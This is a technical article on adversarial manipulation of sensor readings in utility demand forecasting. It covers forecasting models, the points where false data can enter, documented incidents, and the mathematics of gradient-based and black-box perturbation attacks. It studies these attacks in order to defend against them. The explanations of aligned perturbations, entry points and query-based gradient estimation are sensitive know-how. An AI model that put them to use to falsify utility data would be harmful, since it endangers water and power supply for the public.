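# Adversarial Sensor Manipulation in Utility Demand Forecasting

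## How utilities forecast demand from sensor readings

Water and electricity utilities use demand forecasts, which estimate how much customers will use over a coming period, to decide how much to pump, generate and build. Computer models produce these forecasts from meter readings, weather data and the calendar. Adversarial sensor manipulation is the deliberate falsification of those readings to make the forecast wrong. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of a model that predicts consumption in a Spanish water network. No input changed by more than 1% of its scaled range, yet the model's average percentage error rose from about 25% to almost 36%. They did not run pumps on the altered forecasts, so the study does not show how the errors would affect the water supply.

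### Horizons and decisions

How far ahead a utility forecasts depends on the decision it is making. For electricity, IEEE's *Load forecasting* distinguishes four horizons. Operators use forecasts for the next few minutes, up to an hour, to match generation to consumption as it happens (real-time balancing). Companies use forecasts from an hour to a week ahead to decide which power stations to have running (unit commitment) and what to bid in the next day's market. They use forecasts for the coming weeks and months to schedule maintenance and plan fuel stocks, and forecasts for the coming years and decades to guide investment in new generating capacity.

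Water utilities use a coarser split, which Alvisi, Franchini and colleagues describe in *Battle of Water Demand Forecasting*. Short-term forecasts look from a day to a month ahead, and operators use them to set pumps and valves. Long-term forecasts typically look one to ten years ahead and inform network design, prices and restrictions on use. Under the British government's *Water resources planning guideline*, water companies in England and Wales must forecast demand at least 25 years ahead and prepare a new plan at least every five years.

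The forecast horizon also determines how soon a utility can discover an error. It can check tomorrow's forecast against tomorrow's meter readings, but an error in a 25-year forecast may only become obvious after the utility has built a reservoir or failed to build one.

### Inputs

Past consumption is the basic input, because people wash, cook and work at similar hours from one week to the next. Some models use nothing else. Salloom, Kaynak and He (2025), in *A Novel Deep Neural Network Architecture for Real-Time Water Demand Forecasting*, predicted demand in two districts of the Chinese city of Changzhou from the last 96 quarter-hour readings (one day). They note that managers often use only past consumption too, since other data are hard to gather every 15 minutes. Because the Changzhou database updates only once a day, the model has to forecast a whole day by using each prediction as input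 for the next, which carries early errors into later hours.

Forecasting models also use weather and calendar data. Temperature affects heating and cooling, and rain affects irrigation. In two rural Italian districts with large gardens and pools, water demand dropped on rainy summer days, and most of the forecasts that Alvisi and colleagues compared failed to predict the drop. Calendar data identify weekends, holidays, local events and clock changes.

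Long-term forecasts need a wider set of inputs. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) lists those used by PJM, which runs the transmission grid across much of the eastern United States. They include temperature, humidity and wind speed from more than 30 weather stations, industrial output, personal income, rooftop solar generation, electric vehicles and the efficiency of heating and cooling equipment. PJM fits its forecast model to data from January 2016 to August 2025, then runs it through 403 weather scenarios based on the years 1994 to 2024 (Mooney, 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*), so a weather reading can stay in use for decades.

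A short-term model also needs tomorrow's weather, which the utility has to take from a weather forecast, and errors in that forecast carry over into the demand forecast. In June 2026, PJM's forecast of the daily peak was off by more than 3% on eight days, and Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, attribute all eight errors to weather that differed from the forecast. The largest error was on June 18, when it was much cooler than expected and PJM's forecast was 7.47% too high.

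Before a model can use any of these figures, software puts them on a common scale and cuts them into windows of fixed length. Homaei and colleagues use min-max scaling, which turns the lowest value in the data into 0 and the highest into 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

In an invented town, daily consumption has ranged from 400 to 900 cubic meters and temperature from −5 to 45 °C. One week of the town's readings becomes one model input as follows.

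| Day | Consumption (m³) | Temperature (°C) | Scaled consumption | Scaled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 620 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Tuesday | 635 | 25 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Wednesday | 650 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 645 | 26 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Friday | 670 | 28 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Saturday | 710 | 30 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Sunday | 700 | 29 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The model takes the two scaled columns, fourteen numbers in all, and estimates demand for the following Monday. The window then moves forward a day, so each reading enters seven successive inputs, and one false reading can affect seven forecasts. A change of 0.01 on this scale equals 5 cubic meters or half a degree, which few operators would question.

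Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) forecast electricity demand a day ahead in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*. The models they train themselves take one week of hourly readings (168 values), and the software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### Model families

Regression is the simplest approach. The forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, and training finds the weights that best fit past data. An engineer can see from the weights how much a degree of temperature adds to demand. Alvisi and colleagues report that utilities prefer transparent methods when a complex one predicts no better.

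ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) regresses a series on its recent values and the model's recent errors. To remove a trend, it usually models the change from one step to the next instead of the level. Extended versions add weather and calendar terms.

Boosted trees are built from decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions such as whether tomorrow is a holiday. A single small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds many in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

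An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. At each step it updates the memory $C_t$ by the rule

$$C_t = f_t \cdot C_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is new content computed from the current reading and the previous output. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, numbers between 0 and 1, control how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. An odd reading on Tuesday can thus still influence the output on Sunday.

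Transformers, the architecture behind language models, compare all time steps in the window directly with one another, so they can give the same hour last week more weight than the previous hour. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on data from a German transmission area, 200 German low-voltage feeders and 287 Portuguese customers. Transformers cut the error by 6.6% to 10.7% compared with established methods, a useful but modest gain.

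Pretrained forecasting models are trained on many time series from different fields and can forecast a new one with little or no further training. Hertel and colleagues found that one of them, Chronos-2, was competitive on two of their three datasets without any local training, but it handled special events in the transmission data badly.

### Error measures and normal accuracy

Three measures of error recur throughout the field. With $y_t$ for actual demand, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of time steps, they are the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error:

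$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|1 - \frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Suppose demand over four hours, the first at night, was 20, 100, 120 and 80 units, and the forecasts were 25, 95, 100 and 80. The misses are 5, 5, 20 and 0 units, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 7.5. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of 112.5, or about 10.6, which is higher than the MAE because squaring gives the 20-unit miss more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of 25%, 5%, 16.7% and 0%, or about 11.7%. In MAPE, the 5-unit miss at night counts five times as much as the 5-unit miss in the second hour, so a district with very low night demand can have a high MAPE even when the misses barely affect its pumps.

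Researchers have mostly tested their methods on their own data, which makes published figures hard to compare. Salloom and colleagues cite a seasonal ARIMA method with a MAPE of 4.21% on quarter-hour water demand and, at best, 38.12% on hourly demand. In the Battle of Water Demand Forecasting, a competition held for a 2024 conference in Ferrara, 31 teams forecast hourly inflow to the same ten district metered areas in northeastern Italy. The utility meters all the water that enters and leaves these zones, so the figures include leakage. The teams received data from January 2021 onward and predicted four separate weeks in turn. For each week and district, the organizers computed the MAE for the first day, the MAE for the other six days and the largest single error on the first day. They then ranked the teams by their average place across all 120 results.

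The MAE mostly stayed below 10% of a district's average inflow, but the largest hourly error averaged more than 20% of mean inflow in almost every district, and individual values passed 100%. Demand was easier to forecast in large districts than in small ones, presumably because the habits of many users average out. These results somewhat overstate the accuracy a utility could expect in practice, since the organizers supplied the observed weather for each test week instead of a weather forecast.

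The winning team combined more than 50 models and adjusted their weights according to past performance. A naive method that averages demand at the same hour of the week over the previous four weeks would have come 12th, ahead of about two-thirds of the field. Most of the methods that beat it included a simple time-series component of this kind or used one as a check. A utility can check its neural network the same way with little effort.

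Electricity forecasts for large regions are more accurate. PJM's average hourly error was 1.02% in October 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2025, *System Operations Report*) and 1.60% in July 2026 (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). Kaljevic and colleagues found mean absolute percentage errors between about 2.6% and 4.4% on three North American datasets when the models had no information about the coming day's weather.

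They also measured how bad weather data affect forecasts. On the dataset of one anonymous utility, a version of Chronos-2 with extra local training had a MAPE of 2.69% without future temperatures and 1.99% with exact ones. When the researchers added random noise to the temperatures, with five times the spread of a simple statistical model's temperature errors, the MAPE rose to 5.62%, which was worse than using no future temperatures.

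### Errors without an attacker

About 5% of the readings in the Italian competition were missing, and almost every team had to fill gaps before it could start. Other networks lose far more. In *The Tethys Dataset*, Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues (2026) published 91 months of hourly water readings from 24 buildings in a municipal network and documented the defects. Raw availability was 59.4%. Most losses happened on the radio link, because the meters sit in pits under cast-iron covers, and wind and birds shift the antennas. Almost all the meters also stopped reporting during four outages of more than a month, the longest lasting 135 days, so readings from neighboring meters cannot be used to fill those gaps.

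The most instructive defect was in the software that added up meter readings, not in a sensor. Each meter reports a running total, like a car's odometer, and many buildings have two meters. The software added the two totals every hour and treated a missing reading as zero. If the meters stood at 5,000 and 3,000 liters and the second one missed an hour, the building's total fell from 8,000 to 5,000, as if 3,000 liters had flowed back into the main. This produced 205,200 impossible decreases, more than any sensor fault caused in seven years. One line of code fixed the problem by carrying forward a meter's last value when a reading is missing.

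Other defects cannot be fixed this way. Three meters showed the same value throughout their records, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether the counters were stuck or the buildings were unused. One meter's entire record was a single reading of 645,465,551, probably an error code. If the training data included one such value, min-max scaling would compress every true reading into a narrow range near 0.

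Utilities and researchers often fill gaps in sensor readings with estimates. *Filling in the Blanks* (Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same deployment, found that between 20% and 79% of hours were missing, depending on the building. It compared ways of estimating the missing values, from using similar days to neural networks. A forecasting model trained on the filled data fits those estimates as well as the measurements. The 2026 release is stricter, spreading a measured total over gaps of up to a week and leaving 24.1% of hours blank.

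### Faults and attacks

None of these errors was intended to make the forecast wrong. The catalog of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers deliberate interference and excludes design flaws and ordinary inaccuracy. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. In the invented town, an ε of 0.01 lets the attacker change each day's values by up to 5 cubic meters and half a degree. False data injection is the broader term for replacing true measurements with false ones anywhere between the sensor and the program that uses them.

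The two main forms of attack differ in timing. An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model, for example by lowering this week's readings to depress tomorrow's forecast. A poisoning attack manipulates the training data, such as last summer's archived readings. The distinction is less clear in demand forecasting, because today's reading feeds tomorrow's forecast and then joins the archive used for training. Hertel and colleagues found continuous retraining important for accuracy, so a utility that follows good practice may well train on a false reading soon after it arrives.

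Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can choose the perturbation using the model's gradients, which indicate how the error responds to each input. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test of the worst case. An attacker with black-box access knows only the model's outputs or has similar data. NIST defines black-box access more narrowly and classifies an attacker who has similar data as "gray-box," a category between the two.

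Faulty meters drop out whether or not demand is near its peak, and random errors across a week of readings partly cancel. An attacker can choose which readings to alter, when, and in which direction, so that many small errors push the forecast the same way. Any one reading may still look the same in both cases, because a stuck counter, an empty building and a meter whose output someone has frozen all produce a flat line.

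## Where false readings can enter the data

A reading passes through several devices on its way to a forecasting model, and someone could change it at any of them. In *Detection of False Data Injection in Smart Water Metering Infrastructure*, Oluyomi, Bhattacharjee and Das describe the usual path in a smart water network. A household meter sends its readings wirelessly to a data concentrator, a gateway for the surrounding area, which forwards them to the utility's data center.

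Electricity utilities have a similar chain. Yue (2018) describes it in *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)*, for a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research center. Substations send metered consumption over a wide-area network to the control center, where a database (the "historian") stores past load and weather. The forecasting program combines these records with new weather station measurements and a weather forecast. Some utilities rent the forecasting program from an outside company.

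| Entry point | Who could alter a value | Access needed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter or weather instrument | Customer, passer-by, technician | Physical presence, or a way to load new software | Seals and fences, signed firmware |
| Radio link | Anyone within range | Radio equipment, plus the secret key if the link has one | Message authentication, encryption |
| Gateway | Intruder, maintenance contractor | A login or physical access | Authentication from the meter to the data center |
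| Utility database | Employee, contractor, intruder | An account that can change data | Access control, logs of changes |
| Outside weather service | Insider or intruder at the provider | The provider's systems | Authenticated connection, a second provider |
| Hosted forecasting service | Insider or intruder at the vendor | The vendor's systems or the utility's account | Access control, a forecast made in-house for comparison |

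### Meters, radio links and gateways

Suppose a household meter sends the message "meter 17, Monday 08:00, 412 liters." With message authentication, it also sends a short tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$$

where $m$ is the message and $k$ is a secret key that only the meter and the utility hold. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can work out without the key. The utility computes the tag again from the message it receives. If someone has changed 412 to 312 on the way, the two tags differ and the software rejects the reading. Because the message includes the time, the software can also reject an old message that someone sends a second time.

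Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, which protects privacy, because water use reveals when people are at home. But some forms of encryption let an outsider alter a message without the receiver noticing, so a utility needs authentication as well.

The risk also depends on where the utility checks each reading's authentication tag. If the gateway checks the tags and passes on the readings without them, whoever controls the gateway can rewrite the readings of a whole neighborhood. Oluyomi and colleagues treat a compromised concentrator as the more powerful position because an attacker there can intercept, view and alter the data of many meters. If the tags stay with the readings until they reach the data center, an intruder at the gateway can still withhold readings but can no longer change them. Missing readings also do some harm, because the utility may fill the gaps with estimates.

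All this assumes that the meter runs the manufacturer's own firmware, the software stored in the device. Altered firmware could compute a valid tag for a false number. Manufacturers can prevent this by signing each version with a private key, so that the meter installs only software whose signature matches. A signature does not protect the step before the software, where the instrument turns a physical signal into a number. Oluyomi and colleagues list interference at that step as a possible attack. *Internet of Predictable Things* also regards smart meters as weak points because their connections are in places that outsiders can reach.

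Customers have the most obvious reason to falsify a meter, because they want lower bills. Oluyomi and colleagues cite a report of 12 billion gallons of water stolen in California since 2013, though they do not say how much of that involved falsified smart-meter data. They also list business competitors, utility insiders and hostile states as possible attackers.

A customer who under-reports does not care about the forecast but can still distort it. If 50 of 1,000 similar households report 40% too little, the total falls by 2%. In the invented town, that would lower Monday's 620 cubic meters to about 608. The change is roughly 0.025 on the model's scale, more than twice the limit that Homaei and colleagues used in their attack. If the under-reporting is steady, the model learns the lower level and its forecasts match the meter readings, so the utility sees no forecast error even though it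 has to pump more water than forecast. Oluyomi and colleagues point out that under-reporting can also hide leaks, because the utility does not see the increase in use in time.

A utility that forecasts from the flow into a district, as in the Italian competition, counts water even when customers' meters fail to register it. But it depends on a few inflow meters, and a false value in one of them affects the whole district's forecast.

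### The utility's database

A tag protects a single reading, but forecasting models mostly use totals. The utility's software computed the town's 620 cubic meters by adding readings from thousands of meters, and no meter's tag covers that total. No authentication check would have caught the software error that Amaxilatis and colleagues found, which treated missing readings as zeros, because the readings that did arrive were genuine.

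The main protection inside the database is access control, the rules for which accounts may read or change which data. Some staff need permission to change readings because they have to correct faulty values and fill gaps. An intruder with one of their logins can make a false correction that looks routine. A utility can limit the damage by keeping the original readings in a separate archive that nobody can overwrite, and recomputing its totals from them when something looks wrong.

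According to Yue, false readings can come from insiders (disgruntled employees, employees who make mistakes, and contractors with access to the building) or from outsiders (criminals, activists and states), who may get in over the network or physically enter the building. Yue says that in 2018 the industry relied solely on general IT protections to keep forecasting data safe, and that the existing checks for bad data could not cope with coordinated attacks.

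An intruder in the database can change years of readings at once, in either direction. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) explain in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* that raising the stored loads makes forecasts too high, so the company buys electricity it has to resell and equipment it does not need. They say that lowering the loads makes forecasts too low, so the company may build too little capacity, which raises the risk of brownouts and blackouts. The researchers imitated such attacks by altering public load data.

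A Department of Energy (2021) fact sheet on the Brookhaven project lists the forecast's output among the data that an attacker might compromise. Someone who can overwrite the finished forecast does not need to falsify readings or know anything about the model, and improving the model would not prevent the attack.

### Weather services and hosted forecasts

Weather data usually reach the utility over the internet. A secure connection, the kind that web browsers use for banking, confirms that the data come from the provider and that nobody changed them in transit. It does not detect changes made earlier in the provider's own systems.

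*Internet of Predictable Things (IoPT) Framework to Increase Cyber-Physical System Resiliency* (2021) describes the provider of numerical weather predictions as an "open target." In its tests, noise in the forecasting data raised a load forecast's mean absolute percentage error from 5.34% to as much as 8.57%. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also assumes that false temperatures enter through online weather services.

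*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) assumes an attacker who can query the forecasting model without knowing its algorithm or parameters. The attacker alters public weather data before they reach the utility's forecasting server. The utility is restoring power after an outage and needs the forecast to judge how much load will return as it reconnects each part of the network.

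In all these studies the researchers changed the data themselves, so the results show what false weather data could do, but not how hard it would be to break into a weather service. An intrusion there could affect every utility that buys from the provider, though the provider's many other customers might notice an odd value. A utility can compare two providers, but this protects it less if both rely on the same weather station. A false observation may also enter a provider's weather model, which weighs it against observations from many other sources.

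When a utility uses a hosted forecasting service, its own readings also leave its network. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, tested cloud-based forecasting in a simulation of part of Austin, Texas. It built a short-term load forecasting pipeline and a cloud version of the remote terminal unit, the device that normally sits in a substation and relays measurements to the control center. In such a setup, the vendor's staff, or anyone who gets into their accounts, could alter the readings, the model or the forecast. A secure connection would not prevent this, because the tampering would happen before the forecast is sent. The utility can compare the vendor's forecast with a simple one of its own, such as the four-week average that did well in the Italian competition, but this would reveal only large discrepancies.

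### The temperature spike at a Paris airport

Cryptography protects a reading only after the instrument has produced it. If someone warms the air around a thermometer, the thermometer measures that air correctly, its firmware is genuine and its message carries a valid authentication tag, but the utility gets the wrong temperature for the town. A fence or camera may keep people away from the instrument, and a second instrument some distance away can show that the first is an outlier.

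Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that French police are investigating suspected tampering with a weather instrument at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which recorded an unusual jump in temperature on April 15, 2026. An anonymous user of Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, had staked $119 that Paris would pass 64 °F (about 18 °C) that day. The user made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake, so the odds implied a chance of roughly half a percent.

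Météo-France, the national weather service, told NPR of a complaint to the airport police about possible tampering with its equipment. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause for the spike, and Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other weather station in the area had recorded it. The winning bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one, and the trader later deleted the account.

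The claims that someone heated the instrument and that the trader was linked to the spike remain allegations. The suggestions that a hairdryer or lighter was used come from speculation in online forums. The bet alone proves little, since someone wins whenever an unlikely outcome occurs. The comparison with other stations is better evidence that the reading did not reflect the weather, but a faulty instrument could have produced the same pattern.

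The police do not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*), but the order does not establish what happened at the airport. Polymarket now uses an instrument at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, so its bets on Paris weather still depend on a single location.

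If the allegation is true, the motive had nothing to do with electricity or water. But utilities also use airport weather stations, so a false temperature could enter their forecasts as a side effect. The effect on a forecast would depend on how the model summarizes the day's temperatures. If someone raised a reading by 4 °C for ten minutes at the warmest time of day, the average for that hour would rise by about 0.7 °C, the daily average by only 0.03 °C, and the daily maximum by the full 4 °C. In the invented town, a model that used the daily maximum would receive an error of 0.08 on its scale, while one that used the daily average would hardly be affected.

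### Attacks on US water systems in 2026

Hackers have also reached the equipment that utilities use to read sensors and run pumps. By August 1, 2026, water facilities in seven US states had reported intrusions, and the FBI had issued a warning (Moon, 2026, *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US*). Later that month, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said hackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). That figure counts targeted systems, not operational failures, and Abdullahi mentions only "some operational disruptions."

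The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. Many of these were reachable from the public internet. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the consequences included changed passwords, reassigned network addresses, boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* reproduces an alert in which CISA urged owners to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

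Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports that suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, but TechRadar describes the attribution as uncertain. Jones also reports that support was growing for stricter oversight of utilities. The threat continued after the summer, and 700WLW's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026) carried another FBI warning on November 23.

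These attacks show that outsiders can gain access to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The reported damage does not include altered demand forecasts or forecasting data, but flow and tank-level readings often pass through the same controllers on their way to the database. Someone who controls the device could falsify the readings before it sends them, and message authentication would not reveal this if the device holds the key.

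The known disruptions could also affect a forecast without anyone intending it. If a control room looks for a controller at a fixed network address and someone changes that address, the utility may lose the readings as well as the ability to operate the pump, leaving a gap in the archive.

### Incidents involving forecasts

No public report appears to document anyone deliberately distorting a utility's demand forecast with false readings. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a forecast error caused by an attack may look like an ordinary one, such as PJM's on an unexpectedly cool day in June. Without documented cases, research on the subject relies on simulated attacks. Oluyomi and colleagues, for example, generated their own false data because real attack data are hard to obtain.

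*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a "major U.S. load forecasting service provider" but does not name the company or cite a source. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, refers just as vaguely to a 2018 cyberattack on the US power grid.

They may mean the attack on Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company, on March 29, 2018. *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat* (Sobczak, 2018) reports that at least five major energy companies cut their digital connections to the company. Duke Energy Ohio did so to avoid receiving corrupted files. Several customers switched to other ways of scheduling gas deliveries and sending bills, but gas and electricity continued to flow. People familiar with the response suspected ransomware, software that locks victims'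 files until they pay.

The year and the type of customer fit, but Sobczak describes the company as a provider of billing, scheduling and document-sharing services and does not mention load forecasts, so the identification is only a guess. Even if it is correct, the incident provides no evidence that anyone falsified a forecast, though it does show how trouble at one supplier can spread to many energy companies.

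The closest documented case dates from March 2009 and did not involve sensors. An intruder disabled the energy forecast system of Energy Future Holdings, a large Texas power company, for a day, at a cost of more than $26,000. Poulsen (2009) reports in *Ex-Employee Fingered in Texas Power Company Hack* that the company had just fired an employee who programmed models for managing its power stations, but had not shut off his remote access. That afternoon, someone used his account to copy company data and to change and delete files. The FBI traced the connection to his home address and searched the house.

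A spokesperson told InternetNews.com that the company's operations were never at risk, according to Datamation's *Breached VPN Reveals Corporate Insecurity*. The intruder needed only a login that should have stopped working when the employee left, and no knowledge of adversarial perturbations. Staff would also notice the reported damage immediately, because a missing forecast is much more conspicuous than one that is a few percent too low.

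## Why a small change in the readings can shift a forecast

In the Spanish water network, changing the readings by at most 1% of the scaled range made an LSTM's forecasts much worse. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where the largest possible shift in the forecast is simple to calculate.

### The largest shift in a linear forecast

A linear forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

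$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

If someone adds a false amount $\delta_i$ to each input, the forecast moves by

$$\Delta\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

No $\delta_i$ may be larger than ε in either direction, so no term in the sum can be larger than $\varepsilon|w_i|$. It follows that

$$|\Delta\hat{y}| \le \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

An attacker reaches this bound by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. If the errors are random instead, with each reading wrong by ε, up or down with equal chance and independently of the others, the shift averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$.

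A model that reads 30 days of temperature and consumption has 60 inputs. If each input has a weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the aligned shift is 0.01 × 60 × 0.05 = 0.03. The typical random shift is 0.01 × 0.05 × √60, or about 0.004. The aligned shift is therefore √60 times as large, or almost 8 times. In the invented town, where the consumption scale spans 500 cubic meters, the attacker moves the forecast by 15 cubic meters, while random errors typically move it by about 2.

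*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed for image recognition that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by as much as $\varepsilon m n$. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

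The ratio of √n holds only if the weights are about equal. If yesterday's consumption carries nearly all the weight, the ratio is close to 1, and the attacker does little better than chance. Real models fall between these two cases. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained forecasting models were most sensitive to the most recent readings.

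Natural errors do not always cancel either. A thermometer that reads slightly too warm all month raises all 30 temperature readings. In the example, a constant error of 0.01 in temperature alone shifts the forecast by 0.015, half of the worst case.

The weights in the example add up to 3, so the model amplifies small errors. A plain average cannot, because its weights add up to 1. The four-week average that did well in the Italian competition gives each past reading a weight of ¼, so changing each reading by at most ε moves the forecast by at most ε. A model that extends a trend is more exposed. If it adds the change since yesterday to today's demand, its forecast equals twice today's demand minus yesterday's, so raising today's reading by ε and lowering yesterday's by ε raises the forecast by 3ε. For any linear model, an engineer can calculate the largest possible shift before an attack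 by adding up the absolute values of the weights and multiplying by ε.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal how much a small change in the readings can shift a forecast. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) derives conditions under which, as a linear model gains inputs, its error on clean test data falls to zero while its error under attack grows without limit.

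### Converting ε into physical units

Multiplying ε by the range of the data converts it to physical units. If recorded temperatures run from 0 to 40 °C, an ε of 0.01 equals 0.4 °C, compared with half a degree in the invented town. One bad value can greatly widen the range. If the training data included the reading of 645,465,551 that Amaxilatis and colleagues found, an ε of 0.01 would allow changes of about 6.5 million units.

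Researchers also define the limit in different ways. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, allow each value to change by up to 10%, while *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* sets limits in degrees Fahrenheit. These definitions give very different allowances for the town's first Monday, with 620 cubic meters and 24 °C.

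| Study | Limit | Consumption | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homaei and colleagues | 0.01 of the range | 5 m³ | 0.5 °C |
| Su and colleagues | 10% of each value | 62 m³ | 2.4 °C |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* | 4 °F | unchanged | 2.2 °C |

A percentage limit on changes to readings suits consumption better than temperature. At 0 °C it allows no change, and on a warm day it allows a larger change if the temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius.

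Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the size of the allowed change depends on how the data is scaled. For the town's week of consumption, an ε of 0.1 would allow changes of 96 cubic meters if the software used the raw column, but only 0.2 cubic meters if it used the scaled one. A reader therefore cannot judge the size of the attack from ε alone.

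### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but it has a gradient. This is a list of numbers that describe how fast the output changes as each input changes. For small changes, the gradient plays the part of the weights:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

A linear model gives each hour's reading a fixed weight, but in a nonlinear model, the effect of a small change in one reading depends on the current readings. For example, changing the reading for a given hour may shift the forecast a lot during a heat wave but very little in April.

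Goodfellow and colleagues turned this approximation into the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $y$ the value the model should predict. The loss $J$ measures the forecast error, for example as the squared difference between the forecast and $y$. The method computes how the loss changes with each input, using the same procedure that training uses for the parameters. It then keeps only the signs, because each input has its own limit, ε, and the largest shift uses all of it. Every input with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error.

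If the model is linear, this single step reaches the bound. A network's gradient can change along the way, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

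The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than ε. The clip function limits the total change in each input to ε. With ε = 0.01 and steps of 0.004, three steps in the same direction would move an input by 0.012, and clipping reduces that change to 0.01. Many versions start from a random point within the limit, which makes the search less likely to get stuck at a mediocre result.

In the water forecasting test by Homaei and colleagues, the mean absolute percentage error at the 0.01 limit was 35.6% after a single step and 35.7% after repeated steps. This difference has no practical importance, although the paper describes the repeated method as more effective. The similar results suggest that the gradient's signs hardly changed over such a short distance, and that the network therefore behaved much like a linear model there.

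Gradient methods are not certain to find the most damaging attack. For load forecasting networks made of linear pieces, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) finds the optimal attack within a given budget by mixed-integer optimization, which searches over the possible combinations of pieces. A utility that tests a model with gradient methods alone may underestimate the worst-case damage.

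### Attacks without the model's parameters

Both gradient methods need the parameters, which a utility can keep secret. An attacker with black-box access can approximate the gradient instead.

An attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, use it to compute the false readings, and rely on the real model to react in the same way. The data are easy to get in many places. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* used published Swiss load records and historical weather forecasts.

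The other way is to query the model repeatedly. If someone raises one input slightly, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two forecasts, the difference gives the gradient for that input:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+\mu e_i) - f(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu}$$

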